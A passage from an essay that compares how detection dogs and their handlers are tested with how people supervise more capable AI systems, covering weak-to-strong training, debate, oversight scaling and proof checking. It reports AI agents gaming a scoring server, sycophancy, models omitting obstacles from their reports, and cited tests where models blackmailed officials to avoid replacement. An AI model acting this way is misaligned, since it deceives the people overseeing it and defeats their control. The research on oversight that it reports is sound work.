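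DeChant and colleagues compared the two procedures with 53 of their teams and found no reliable difference in accuracy. However, the same researcher knew where the target was in both cases, and simply faced the wall in the search they called double-blind. The researcher also knew about the risk of giving unintentional cues. A careful evaluator who knows the location therefore need not spoil a test, but this gives little reassurance about an ordinary evaluator, since even Pfungst had trouble suppressing the cues he gave Hans.

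Double-blind tests make it hard to reward the dog correctly. Leemans, Hoummady and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, rewarded their dogs for every indication in the double-blind runs, because nobody present knew which were right. This may do little harm over four runs, but if it continued, the dogs would learn that any container earned a toy. Mallikarjun and colleagues handled this better in their field test. Only one researcher knew where the infected samples were, and that researcher watched by video call, out of the dog's sight. When a dog alerted at the right place, the researcher told a colleague in the field to sound the clicker.

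In real searches, usually nobody knows whether the target is there. If an explosives dog passes a suitcase without alerting, nobody opens it. If the dog alerts, somebody may open the suitcase, but the dog needs its reward within moments to connect it with the alert. Drug searches are harder still, because courts have accepted that a dog may smell drugs for some time after they are gone, perhaps as long as 72 hours. A dog that alerts to a car that held marijuana yesterday has done what it was trained to do and should be rewarded, even though the police officer wanted to find drugs and there are none in the car.

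On the job, a handler who rewards every alert will eventually reward false ones, but a dog that is never rewarded may lose interest. Handlers therefore depend heavily on training with samples whose location somebody knows. HITS K9's *The Double Blind Training Trap*, an article for police dog trainers, dismisses double-blind training as "shared ignorance", though it accepts double-blind testing. The article is right that a dog needs prompt and accurate feedback to learn, but the video call shows that nobody near the dog has to know where the sample is.

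If handlers always know where the training samples are, the dog may learn to watch the handler instead of searching. According to FIU News' *new study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*, the chemist Lauryn DeGreeff also warns that repetitive training makes it easy for dogs to find shortcuts to the reward. The dogs treat detection as a game and don't know they are protecting people.

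### A standard that no team met

DeGreeff and her colleagues tested 56 working explosives teams against a national standard (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025, *Explosive detection canines in the field*). The teams came from police forces, government agencies and private companies, and the tests took place at three sites in the United States. The standard, ANSI/ASB 092, which a committee of experts published in 2022, requires a team to find at least 90% of the targets and give false alerts at fewer than 10% of the blank and distracting items. The teams searched rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage for six explosives, and checked lines of 24 boxes. They also did more realistic searches, such as checking people with bags.

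None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met the standard. The best found 88% of the targets, with a false-alert rate of 6%. Seven others found more than 70%, and 15 found less than 35%.

Luck cannot explain why all 54 teams failed, though the best team may have failed by chance. Two full days of the standard's tests contained only 22 targets, and a team that finds 90% of targets in the long run would have a 38% chance of finding fewer than 90% in a test of that length.

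Karpinsky and colleagues offer several explanations. The standard may be stricter than the tests these teams normally take, some of which have smaller search areas or leave out the line of boxes. Four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, and some teams may come across them only once or twice a year. Heat, tiredness and nerves may also have affected the dogs and their handlers.

The second day's results give some support to the idea that teams lacked practice with certain explosives. At the first site, detection of one explosive rose from 28% to 74%, and detection of another rose from 8% to 50%. The teams had also become used to the test by then, which could explain part of the improvement. But at the third site, results mostly stayed the same or got worse, and detection of one explosive fell from 92% to 35%.

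Teams had particular trouble with parcels. At the first site, the researchers taped the boxes shut, and on the first day only 5% of teams found one of the explosives hidden in them. On the second day, 67% did. At another site, where the boxes were untaped, 70% found it on the first day and all of them on the second. Many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* gives preliminary evidence that less than a day of structured training may help, though the dogs might have improved through repetition alone.

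Not all of these explanations excuse the failures, because someone who mails a bomb will seal the parcel and may well use an explosive that the local dogs rarely encounter.

The false alerts also suggest that some dogs had learned the wrong odour. They were most common at marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store explosives, but dogs also alerted at empty training containers. A dog that has only found explosives in such a container may treat the container as part of the target, much as the disease-detecting dogs used the dipstick. Trainers can prevent this by including the same pens, bags and containers in their blank searches.

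The second site had the most correct alerts and the most false ones. In the standard's searches, its false-alert rate was 13%, compared with 6% at the first site. The teams there may have been more willing to report an alert when they were unsure, rather than better at smelling explosives. This may be sensible when a miss could kill people, but it makes a team's success rate hard to interpret without its false-alert rate.

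The tests were single-blind, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have given unintentional clues. If the clues pointed towards the explosives, the teams' true performance was worse than their scores.

### What handlers say about testing

Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, interviewed handlers waiting their turn at two of the three sites. Many welcomed a hard test, and one said it was better to make mistakes there than in the field. Others thought parts of it were unfair because the cardboard boxes slid about and earlier dogs may have left traces that distracted later ones. One handler blamed a false alert on a type of container the dog had never seen.

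Several handlers asked for a list of the distracting items a test might include. The researchers are wary of providing one because teams could train their dogs to ignore those particular items. A dog that had learned to ignore marker pens and taco seasoning might pass the test and still alert to another harmless item.

Sucher and colleagues also surveyed handlers of explosives detection dogs across the United States, and 62 completed the questionnaire. Of those who answered, 90% trained for more than four hours a week and 74% had a national certificate for their dog, but 26% used no training guide and 65% did not know the standards written by the committee behind Standard 092. In the interviews, one handler complained that nothing requires a certified team to keep training. The standard recommends at least 16 hours a month, but another handler's unit was so short-staffed that they could rarely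 run their dog.

Handlers said they watch for subtle changes in the dog as well as the trained alert, which can help them find a target they would otherwise miss. In the experiment by DeChant and colleagues, when a team missed a target, the professional dogs had spent about 9.5 seconds longer sniffing it than a similar spot nearby, and the sport dogs 3 seconds longer. An attentive handler might have noticed and searched there again. But a handler who relies on subtle changes also has more chances to see what they expect, and the experiments with Oliver show how easily people do that with a dog.

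The handlers' other concern was that there is almost never a bomb to find in a real search. One described running the dog past about 500 cars, none of which contained a bomb. Searches like this are hard to reproduce in training, and it is hard to keep a dog interested when it so rarely finds anything. The rarity of bombs also affects how likely an alert is to be correct.

### How often an alert is right

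Suppose a dog and handler perform like the best team in the trials, with an 88% chance of reporting each item that holds a target and a 6% chance of reporting each item that doesn't. If they check 100,000 items and 1 in 1,000 holds a target, they will on average report 88 of the 100 targets and 5,994 of the 99,900 other items. Only 88 of those 6,082 alerts, or about 1.4%, are correct.

In general, if a share b of the items hold a target, the share of alerts that are right is

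0.88b / (0.88b + 0.06(1 − b)).

The share b is the *base rate*. The same team's alerts mean very different things at different base rates.

| Items that hold a target | Alerts that are right | Items without an alert that hold a target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | about 1 in 7,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | about 1 in 780 |
| 1 in 10 | 62% | about 1 in 70 |

The dog is still very useful at the lowest base rate. If inspectors open only the items it reports, they open 6,082 instead of 100,000 and find 88 of the 100 targets. But an alert alone would be poor evidence against the owner of any particular suitcase.

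A 6% false-alert rate may be an overestimate for ordinary luggage, because the trials included deliberate distractions. At that rate, a search of 500 blank cars would produce about 30 false alerts. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 47% of alerts would be right even if only 1 in 1,000 items held a target. But it is hard to show that a team is that good. A team with a false-alert rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of clearing 100 blank items without a mistake, so a perfect result on 100 items is weak evidence of a rate as low as 0.1%.

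A second dog can help if it makes different mistakes. If 1 item in 1,000 held a target and two teams with the original rates made errors independently, about 18% of the items that both reported would hold a target. Their errors may not be independent in practice, because both dogs may alert at the same marker pen and the second handler may know what the first one reported.

Police often use drug dogs when they already suspect somebody, which makes a base rate of 1 in 10 more plausible than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 62% of alerts would be right, assuming that the handler's suspicion has no effect on the alert. If suspicion made false alerts five times as common, at 30%, and left the rate of correct alerts unchanged, only about 25% of alerts would be right. As Ensminger and Papet point out, if the handler passes a hunch to the dog, the alert does not independently support the hunch. The officer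 may still count it as a second reason to search the car.

### Florida v. Harris

Courts in the United States decide when a dog's alert gives police *probable cause*, a good enough reason to search a car without the driver's consent. In Florida, a dog named Aldo alerted at Clayton Harris's truck during two traffic stops. Police found methamphetamine ingredients, which Aldo had not been trained to detect, in the first search and nothing of interest in the second. The handler, who had kept field records only of alerts that led to an arrest, suggested that Aldo had smelled traces of drugs.

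Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the evidence from the search should not have been used. According to Ensminger and Papet, the court reasoned that training and certification were not enough to show that a dog was reliable, because they did not account for false alerts, leftover odour or handler mistakes. Judges also needed to know how often the dog had alerted in the field without anybody finding drugs, and nobody could work this out from Aldo's records.

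The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held that judges should consider all the circumstances rather than require a fixed list of records. It also regarded field records as a poor measure of a dog's reliability. These records omit most of the cars in which the dog missed drugs, because nobody searches those cars. They may also count an alert as false when the dog smelled drugs that were well hidden or had recently been in the car. Controlled tests are more informative because somebody knows where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The defendant can challenge the quality of the test or argue that the officer cued the dog.

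The Court was right about the gaps in field records, but even an incomplete record can show that a dog's alerts mean little. Ensminger and Papet describe an Arizona case in which a dog alerted nearly every time police used it. The state attributed this to leftover odour, but the trial judge replied that if virtually every car smelled of drugs, it was hard to see why the police needed a dog. The alert rate was enough to show that the alerts did not distinguish one car from another, even without knowing which were false.

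Whether the Court's confidence in controlled tests is justified also depends on how good the tests are. A certificate provides little evidence about false alerts if the test had no blank searches, or about cueing if the evaluator knew where the samples were. Most of the explosives handlers in the 2026 survey had a national certificate for their dog, yet none of the teams in the trials met Standard 092. The survey and the trials did not necessarily involve the same handlers, and drug dogs may do better. Even so, two certified dogs may have passed tests of very different difficulty.

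Cueing is hard for a defendant to prove. According to Canine Chronicle, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers noted that handlers often approach a vehicle with expectations that can influence the dog. Video of the search can help. Ensminger and Papet cite cases in which judges watched it and decided that the dog had not clearly alerted, or that the handler's movements had prompted the dog. In other cases, judges accepted that only the handler could tell what the dog's behaviour meant, which means nobody else can check the handler's interpretation.

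Even a rigorous test of a dog cannot show how likely a particular car is to contain drugs after an alert, because that also depends on the base rate. Probable cause does not require a better than even chance, and the Court has declined to set a numerical threshold. With the rates used above, an alert would probably be enough for probable cause if the car already had a 1 in 10 chance of containing drugs. If the car were picked at random from a thousand, of which one contained drugs, the chance after an alert would be 1.4%.

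Police usually follow an alert with a search, which lets them check the alert. Under a draft standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, a dog team's result alone is not enough to charge somebody. This protects people from conviction on a false alert, but they still have to wait at the roadside while the police search their car.

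## People supervising AI systems that outperform them

Researchers use much the same method to study how a weak supervisor manages a stronger AI system as examiners use to test detection dogs. They choose tasks whose answers they know, have a person or a weaker model that doesn't know the answers supervise the system, and then compare the results with the correct answers.

### A weak model trains a strong one

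In 2023, nobody could test how people would supervise a system far more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) therefore used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the system. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
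2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. That score is the *strong ceiling*.

The large model's success is the share of the gap between the small model and the ceiling that it recovers:

share recovered = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 75% after learning from the small one, the share of the gap closed is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half.

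On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from the labels of a model about as capable as GPT-2. It would have recovered none of the gap by copying the labels, because it would have repeated every mistake. Burns and colleagues think that the large model already knew how to do most of these tasks from earlier training on text, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. Similarly, the owners who found their dog's toy could manage with many poor signals and a few good ones.

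The results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost none of the gap when the smallest models supervised them, though they could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. The third task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task comes closest to learning what a principal wants. The large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%.

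Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also training the large model to be confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the large model's answer is better than the label. On a question about what the principal wants, a confident model may override the principal, like the guide robot that lacked the information that its handler liked to walk past a friend's café.

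The researchers also warn that their set-up may have been too easy in two ways. The large models had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a superhuman model may have to do things that no person has written down. Such a model will also know a lot about how people think, so it may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

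### Copied mistakes

The large models did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was large, the large model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to fit the wrong labels too. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have.

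In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which mistakes get through. They trained 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 of the same language tasks. The supervisors averaged 79.2%. The stronger models, or students, averaged 82.5% after learning from the supervisors and 86.3% after learning from correct answers. Learning from the supervisors therefore took the students 3.3 points, or 46%, of the 7.1-point distance from the supervisors' score to the score they reached with correct answers.

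Goel and colleagues then selected the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. Students trained by weak supervisors answered 71.9% of these correctly. They repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28%, since each question has only two possible answers.

The students gained more when they and their supervisors tended to make different mistakes, just as a second detection dog is more useful if it doesn't alert at the same marker pens as the first. This matters because developers increasingly use AI models to supervise other AI models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama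 model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%).

Random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a student model learns from those labels. If the supervisor mislabels one review in ten at random, the mistakes follow no pattern the student can learn, so it does best by learning what positive reviews have in common. If the supervisor takes every sarcastic review literally, a student that can recognise sarcasm may learn to misread it in the same way.

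Mathematical work on simplified models supports this. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if a badly tuned supervisor's errors come mainly from chance variation in its own training data, a suitable student's errors can always shrink faster than the supervisor's as the amount of training data grows, but if they come mainly from systematic bias, this is possible only in some settings. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the more accurate of two supervisors can be the worse teacher.

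People's mistakes are often systematic. The viewers who rated the mood of Oliver, a dog, judged it by the scene around him, and a model that learned from their ratings could learn to do the same. Its answers would then closely match theirs, which might look like success to anyone without a better measure of how Oliver felt.

### Better methods, with a caveat

Newer methods try to get useful guidance from a weak model without making the strong one imitate it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation pulls a strong model towards the weak one's level. Its method instead compares two weak models, one of which is better at the task, and applies the difference between them to the strong model, which learns from the direction of improvement rather than from a weak model's answers.

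The outcome also depends on what the strong model learned earlier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines models trained to reason with few or unreliable rewards. Models that soon stopped improving in training often gave correct answers with reasoning that did not support them. They had memorised answers and did not improve on new problems. Training them first on worked examples of explicit reasoning helped.

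The largest improvement came when AI agents did the research themselves. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a strong model had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer from a model about an eighth of its size. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the strong model recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97%.

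*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes several of the agents' methods. One estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong about each example and relies more on the strong model's own predictions where the weak model seems unreliable. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, although another good method made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance.

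The 97% also depended on help that a real supervisor would not have. The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked to a server that scored them against those answers, and keep whatever worked. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no such server. The result shows that a good method existed for those models and data, but not that anyone could have found it with only the weak model's labels.

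In the study, people also directed agents that outperformed them at a specific task. The researchers set the goal and used a score to measure how well the agents did, so they didn't have to invent the methods themselves. But some agents raised the score in ways the researchers had not wanted. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. On the coding problems, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified these entries, which they could do only because they also inspected the methods.

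### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change with the difference in ability. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tried to defeat it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, based in this case on which chatbot's answers users prefer. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger side should win with probability

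1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11,

or about 91% of the time. This is how often the overseer would succeed in each game at that gap.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly against them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
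| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The success rate is by far the highest in debate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the judge learned almost nothing from the debate. In the other games, an overseer that acted at random would almost never win. The success rate generally falls further as the capability gap grows, but in debate it levels off near 50%.

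Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages by fitting straight lines to the results of many pairings and assuming the lines would continue. The models also acted as hostile systems only because the researchers told them to, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of a system with its own aims.

The figures also don't show why overseers fail. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often mainly because they were more likely to write a working program. When their programs worked, the hidden flaws were no harder to notice than those of weaker models. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. An overseer's chances therefore depend on how much each side gains from extra ability at the particular task, as well as on the size of the gap in ability between them.

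One proposal for supervising a much more capable AI system is to work up to it in small steps. People or a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the method helps only if small steps are much safer than large ones.

Suppose the overseer is 400 points less capable than the system, and that equally capable models each win the oversight game half the time. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, overseeing the system in one step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 5.8% of the time. Now suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points. One step then succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three, the overall success rate falls to 56%.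 Smaller steps therefore help when the game already favours the overseer, but not when the overseer has no such advantage.

Even a good success rate may not be enough if people must repeat the process with each new generation of models and cannot recover from a failure. With a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of seven successes in a row is about 48%.

### Two advisers who disagree

A person who can't judge an expert's answer may do better by listening to a second expert argue against it, since each expert has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people in all, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus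 4.5 defended opposite answers in three short turns each, and the judges chose between the answers before and after reading the debate.

The judges were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

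This is encouraging for debate, but a judge who is right 58% of the time is still wrong in about two cases out of five. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was small enough to be due to chance. When groups of similar judges discussed the question, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse was true in more diverse groups.

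Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models did the judging. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may help explain the difference. In its experiments, a strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

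In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the critic's advantage was easy to see in individual cases, where it could name an input on which a program would fail and the judge could then work through that input. One such criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

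### Proofs that a weaker party can check

An input that makes a program fail may be hard to find but easy to check. The same is true of many mathematical results. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

A *formal proof* is a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and its author could have made ten different moves at each. There are then 10^100 possible sequences, and finding the right one may take great skill. But a simple program can check the proof by confirming that each of the 100 steps follows the rules. It can do this without the ability to find those steps or any information about why the author chose them.

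In November 2026, an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has certified the proof. Human experts have also gone through and understood it.

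This is the most favourable kind of case for a weaker principal. People had stated exactly what they wanted, and Lean could confirm that they had got it, even though nobody had been able to find the proof before. Lean's check did not depend on the experts' understanding or on the honesty of the system that wrote the proof.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would also certify a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Mathematicians can check this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean cannot give them an understanding of the proof, which is also valuable because the proof's ideas may help with other problems.

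Without a program such as Lean, a person has to do the checking and may make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person questioning a stronger model and distinguishes two ways a check can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when the person does it correctly, or the person may make a mistake in doing it.

Suppose a spot check, done properly, has an even chance of exposing a false claim, but the person checking botches 5% of checks in a way that makes any claim look true. A false claim then passes one check with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05, or 52.5%, and passes ten independent checks about once in 630 attempts. So a weak checker can be quite safe if they can ask many separate questions. But if the person misunderstands the subject, the same mistake may affect all ten checks, so repeating them adds little.

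### Tasks without a checker

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A business plan can't be checked step by step against fixed rules, and it may take years to find out whether it worked. Even then, nobody knows how a different plan would have done. Programs are easier to check because people can run them, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

This also makes it hard to measure how capable AI systems are. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly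 seven working weeks. To compare models with people on tasks that long, evaluators would have to pay skilled people for weeks of work on each task.

METR, a research organisation, also gave models work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are weaker where success is hard to define, although Kinniment and colleagues find that they are improving there too.

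People mark such tests by their own judgement, which works while they know better than the models. If a model one day designed a good evaluation whose merits METR's staff couldn't recognise, they might mark it as useless, just as a dog would prefer the vet who gives it a biscuit and skips the vaccination.

### Telling users what they already believe

When people can't check an answer, they may reward the one they like. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings, so this affects what chatbots learn to say. Suppose users are wrong about 30% of the questions they ask and give high ratings only to answers that agree with them. A chatbot that always agreed would get a high rating every time, while one that always told the truth would get one only 70% of the time. Training on these ratings would favour the chatbot that always agreed, even if every user wanted the truth.

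Real ratings are less extreme, but there is evidence of the same tendency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which chatbots prone to flattery took the user's side more often than people judging the same situations did. Users preferred these chatbots to less flattering ones and trusted them more. In another study the paper cites, researchers found real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions became less in line with reality. The users rated those conversations favourably.

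Agreement from such a chatbot is no more independent than a dog's alert that its handler has cued. A user could avoid this by asking without revealing the answer they expect.

Flattery also resembles the copied mistakes in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. In both cases, training rewards the model for agreeing with its supervisor, and the easiest way to agree may be to predict what the supervisor would say. A more capable model can predict this more accurately. The large models in the experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but they had seen far fewer mistakes by small models than a chatbot has seen by people.

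### Leaving out what went wrong

Omissions from an agent's report can also mislead a principal who relies on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception".

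The name implies an intention to mislead, but a user is equally badly off if the model leaves out the obstacle for some other reason. Someone who asks for a summary of five sales reports and receives a fluent page has no reason to suspect that one of the files was missing. A reader can at least check a false statement, but an omission gives them nothing to check, much as a handler gets no signal when a detection dog walks past a suitcase without alerting.

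High ability does not seem to stop an agent from misreading what its principal wants. People misread dogs despite being much more intelligent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also writes that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user meant that. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, so it can't show how common the problem is.

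### Overseers who lose practice

As agents do more of the work, the people overseeing them have more to check and less practice at doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this gradually makes them worse overseers. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called the problem an "irony of automation". The better an automated system works, the less its operators practise, and so the less prepared they are for the rare moment when they have to take over. Guide dog handlers face a mild version of this problem when their dogs steer so smoothly that the handlers learn little about the street.

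An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times during a task. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced software developers, who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts partly because they save time and are usually harmless.

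The approvals may then affect later models. If developers treat each one as a sign of good work, training will favour whatever tired people approve quickly, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim, and the next model's work will be harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened. Much of their other evidence comes from self-reports and studies of older kinds of automation, so the size of the effects with AI agents is uncertain. People might also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works.

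Suggested remedies include regular breaks, some work without AI, and having users write down their own view before they see the agent's. Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer notices them. A similar test for the agent is to ask it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and see whether it says the file is missing.

These tests check agents and their overseers much as blank searches and hidden samples check detection dogs and their handlers. An overseer who misses 8 out of 20 planted errors is probably missing many real ones too. But people can plant only the kinds of error they know how to make, and a far more capable agent might make kinds that none of them has thought of.

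## Where the comparison between dogs and AI systems fails

An AI system might work out how to pass a test without doing the job, whereas an explosives dog will not. On the other hand, dogs could not change human nature, but people can decide how to train an AI system. Differences like these limit what anyone can conclude about AI from dogs. Some may make AI systems harder to direct than the comparison suggests, and others may make them easier.

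### People train the agent

People can still shape the AI systems they build, but dogs never trained the human species or chose which people had children. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) draws a similar contrast between people and gorillas, which have no effective way to shape human behaviour. People have a large advantage because they can choose the training material, compare versions of a system and discard one that behaves badly before anybody depends on it, as a guide dog school does with its dogs.

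Training does not reliably give dogs the character that schools want, so schools discard many of them. A weak principal would especially want its agent to care for weaker beings, but it may be hard to instil that care in AI permanently. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions with compassionate answers. The first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text, so the type of text may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

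Commercial systems go through far more training than that. Developers can test a system again after each stage and restore a trait it has lost, but only if they can measure the trait and the system is not faking it during the test.

### A shared language

Unlike a dog, a person can ask for a vaccination. People can also give an AI system instructions that cover things they have not thought of, such as "Tell me about any serious health risk I have overlooked, but don't act until I agree." They can write the instruction down, compare the result with it later, pay somebody else to look for mistakes, and turn to courts and regulators.

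AI systems have learned from human writing, which makes such instructions easier to follow. The philosopher Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that they learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Natural selection, by contrast, could not give early humans the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, because they had no such concept. Developers can aim for honesty because the system already understands the concept, though understanding it does not make the system honest.

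Human writing also describes how the strong use the weak. Writing about dogs, for example, describes people who nurse old dogs and breeders who produce dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that models learn both hierarchies in which superiors protect those who obey them and relationships based on coercion. High stakes, or a threat to the model's continued operation, can shift the balance between the two.

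### What a dog handler need not worry about

People's care for dogs rests partly on evolved feeling, and an AI system may have nothing like it. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) adds that shared biology helps people understand animals. People know why a bird flies away or a bee stings, because they too run from danger and fight back. Future AI agents would not have bodies like ours, family ties or our experience of ageing, so they could be harder to understand than any animal.

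The best reply is that people's feeling for dogs has only partly protected them. Shelters still kill healthy dogs. An agent without feelings might treat people better than people treat dogs if it reliably followed rules against harming them. But those rules would have to cover every important case, while people can respond to a dog's yelp without needing a rule.

A detection dog may take a shortcut to its toy, but it does not plan around its handler as an AI agent can. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A good test result is weaker evidence about an agent that can plan this way, because passing would help it whatever its goals were.

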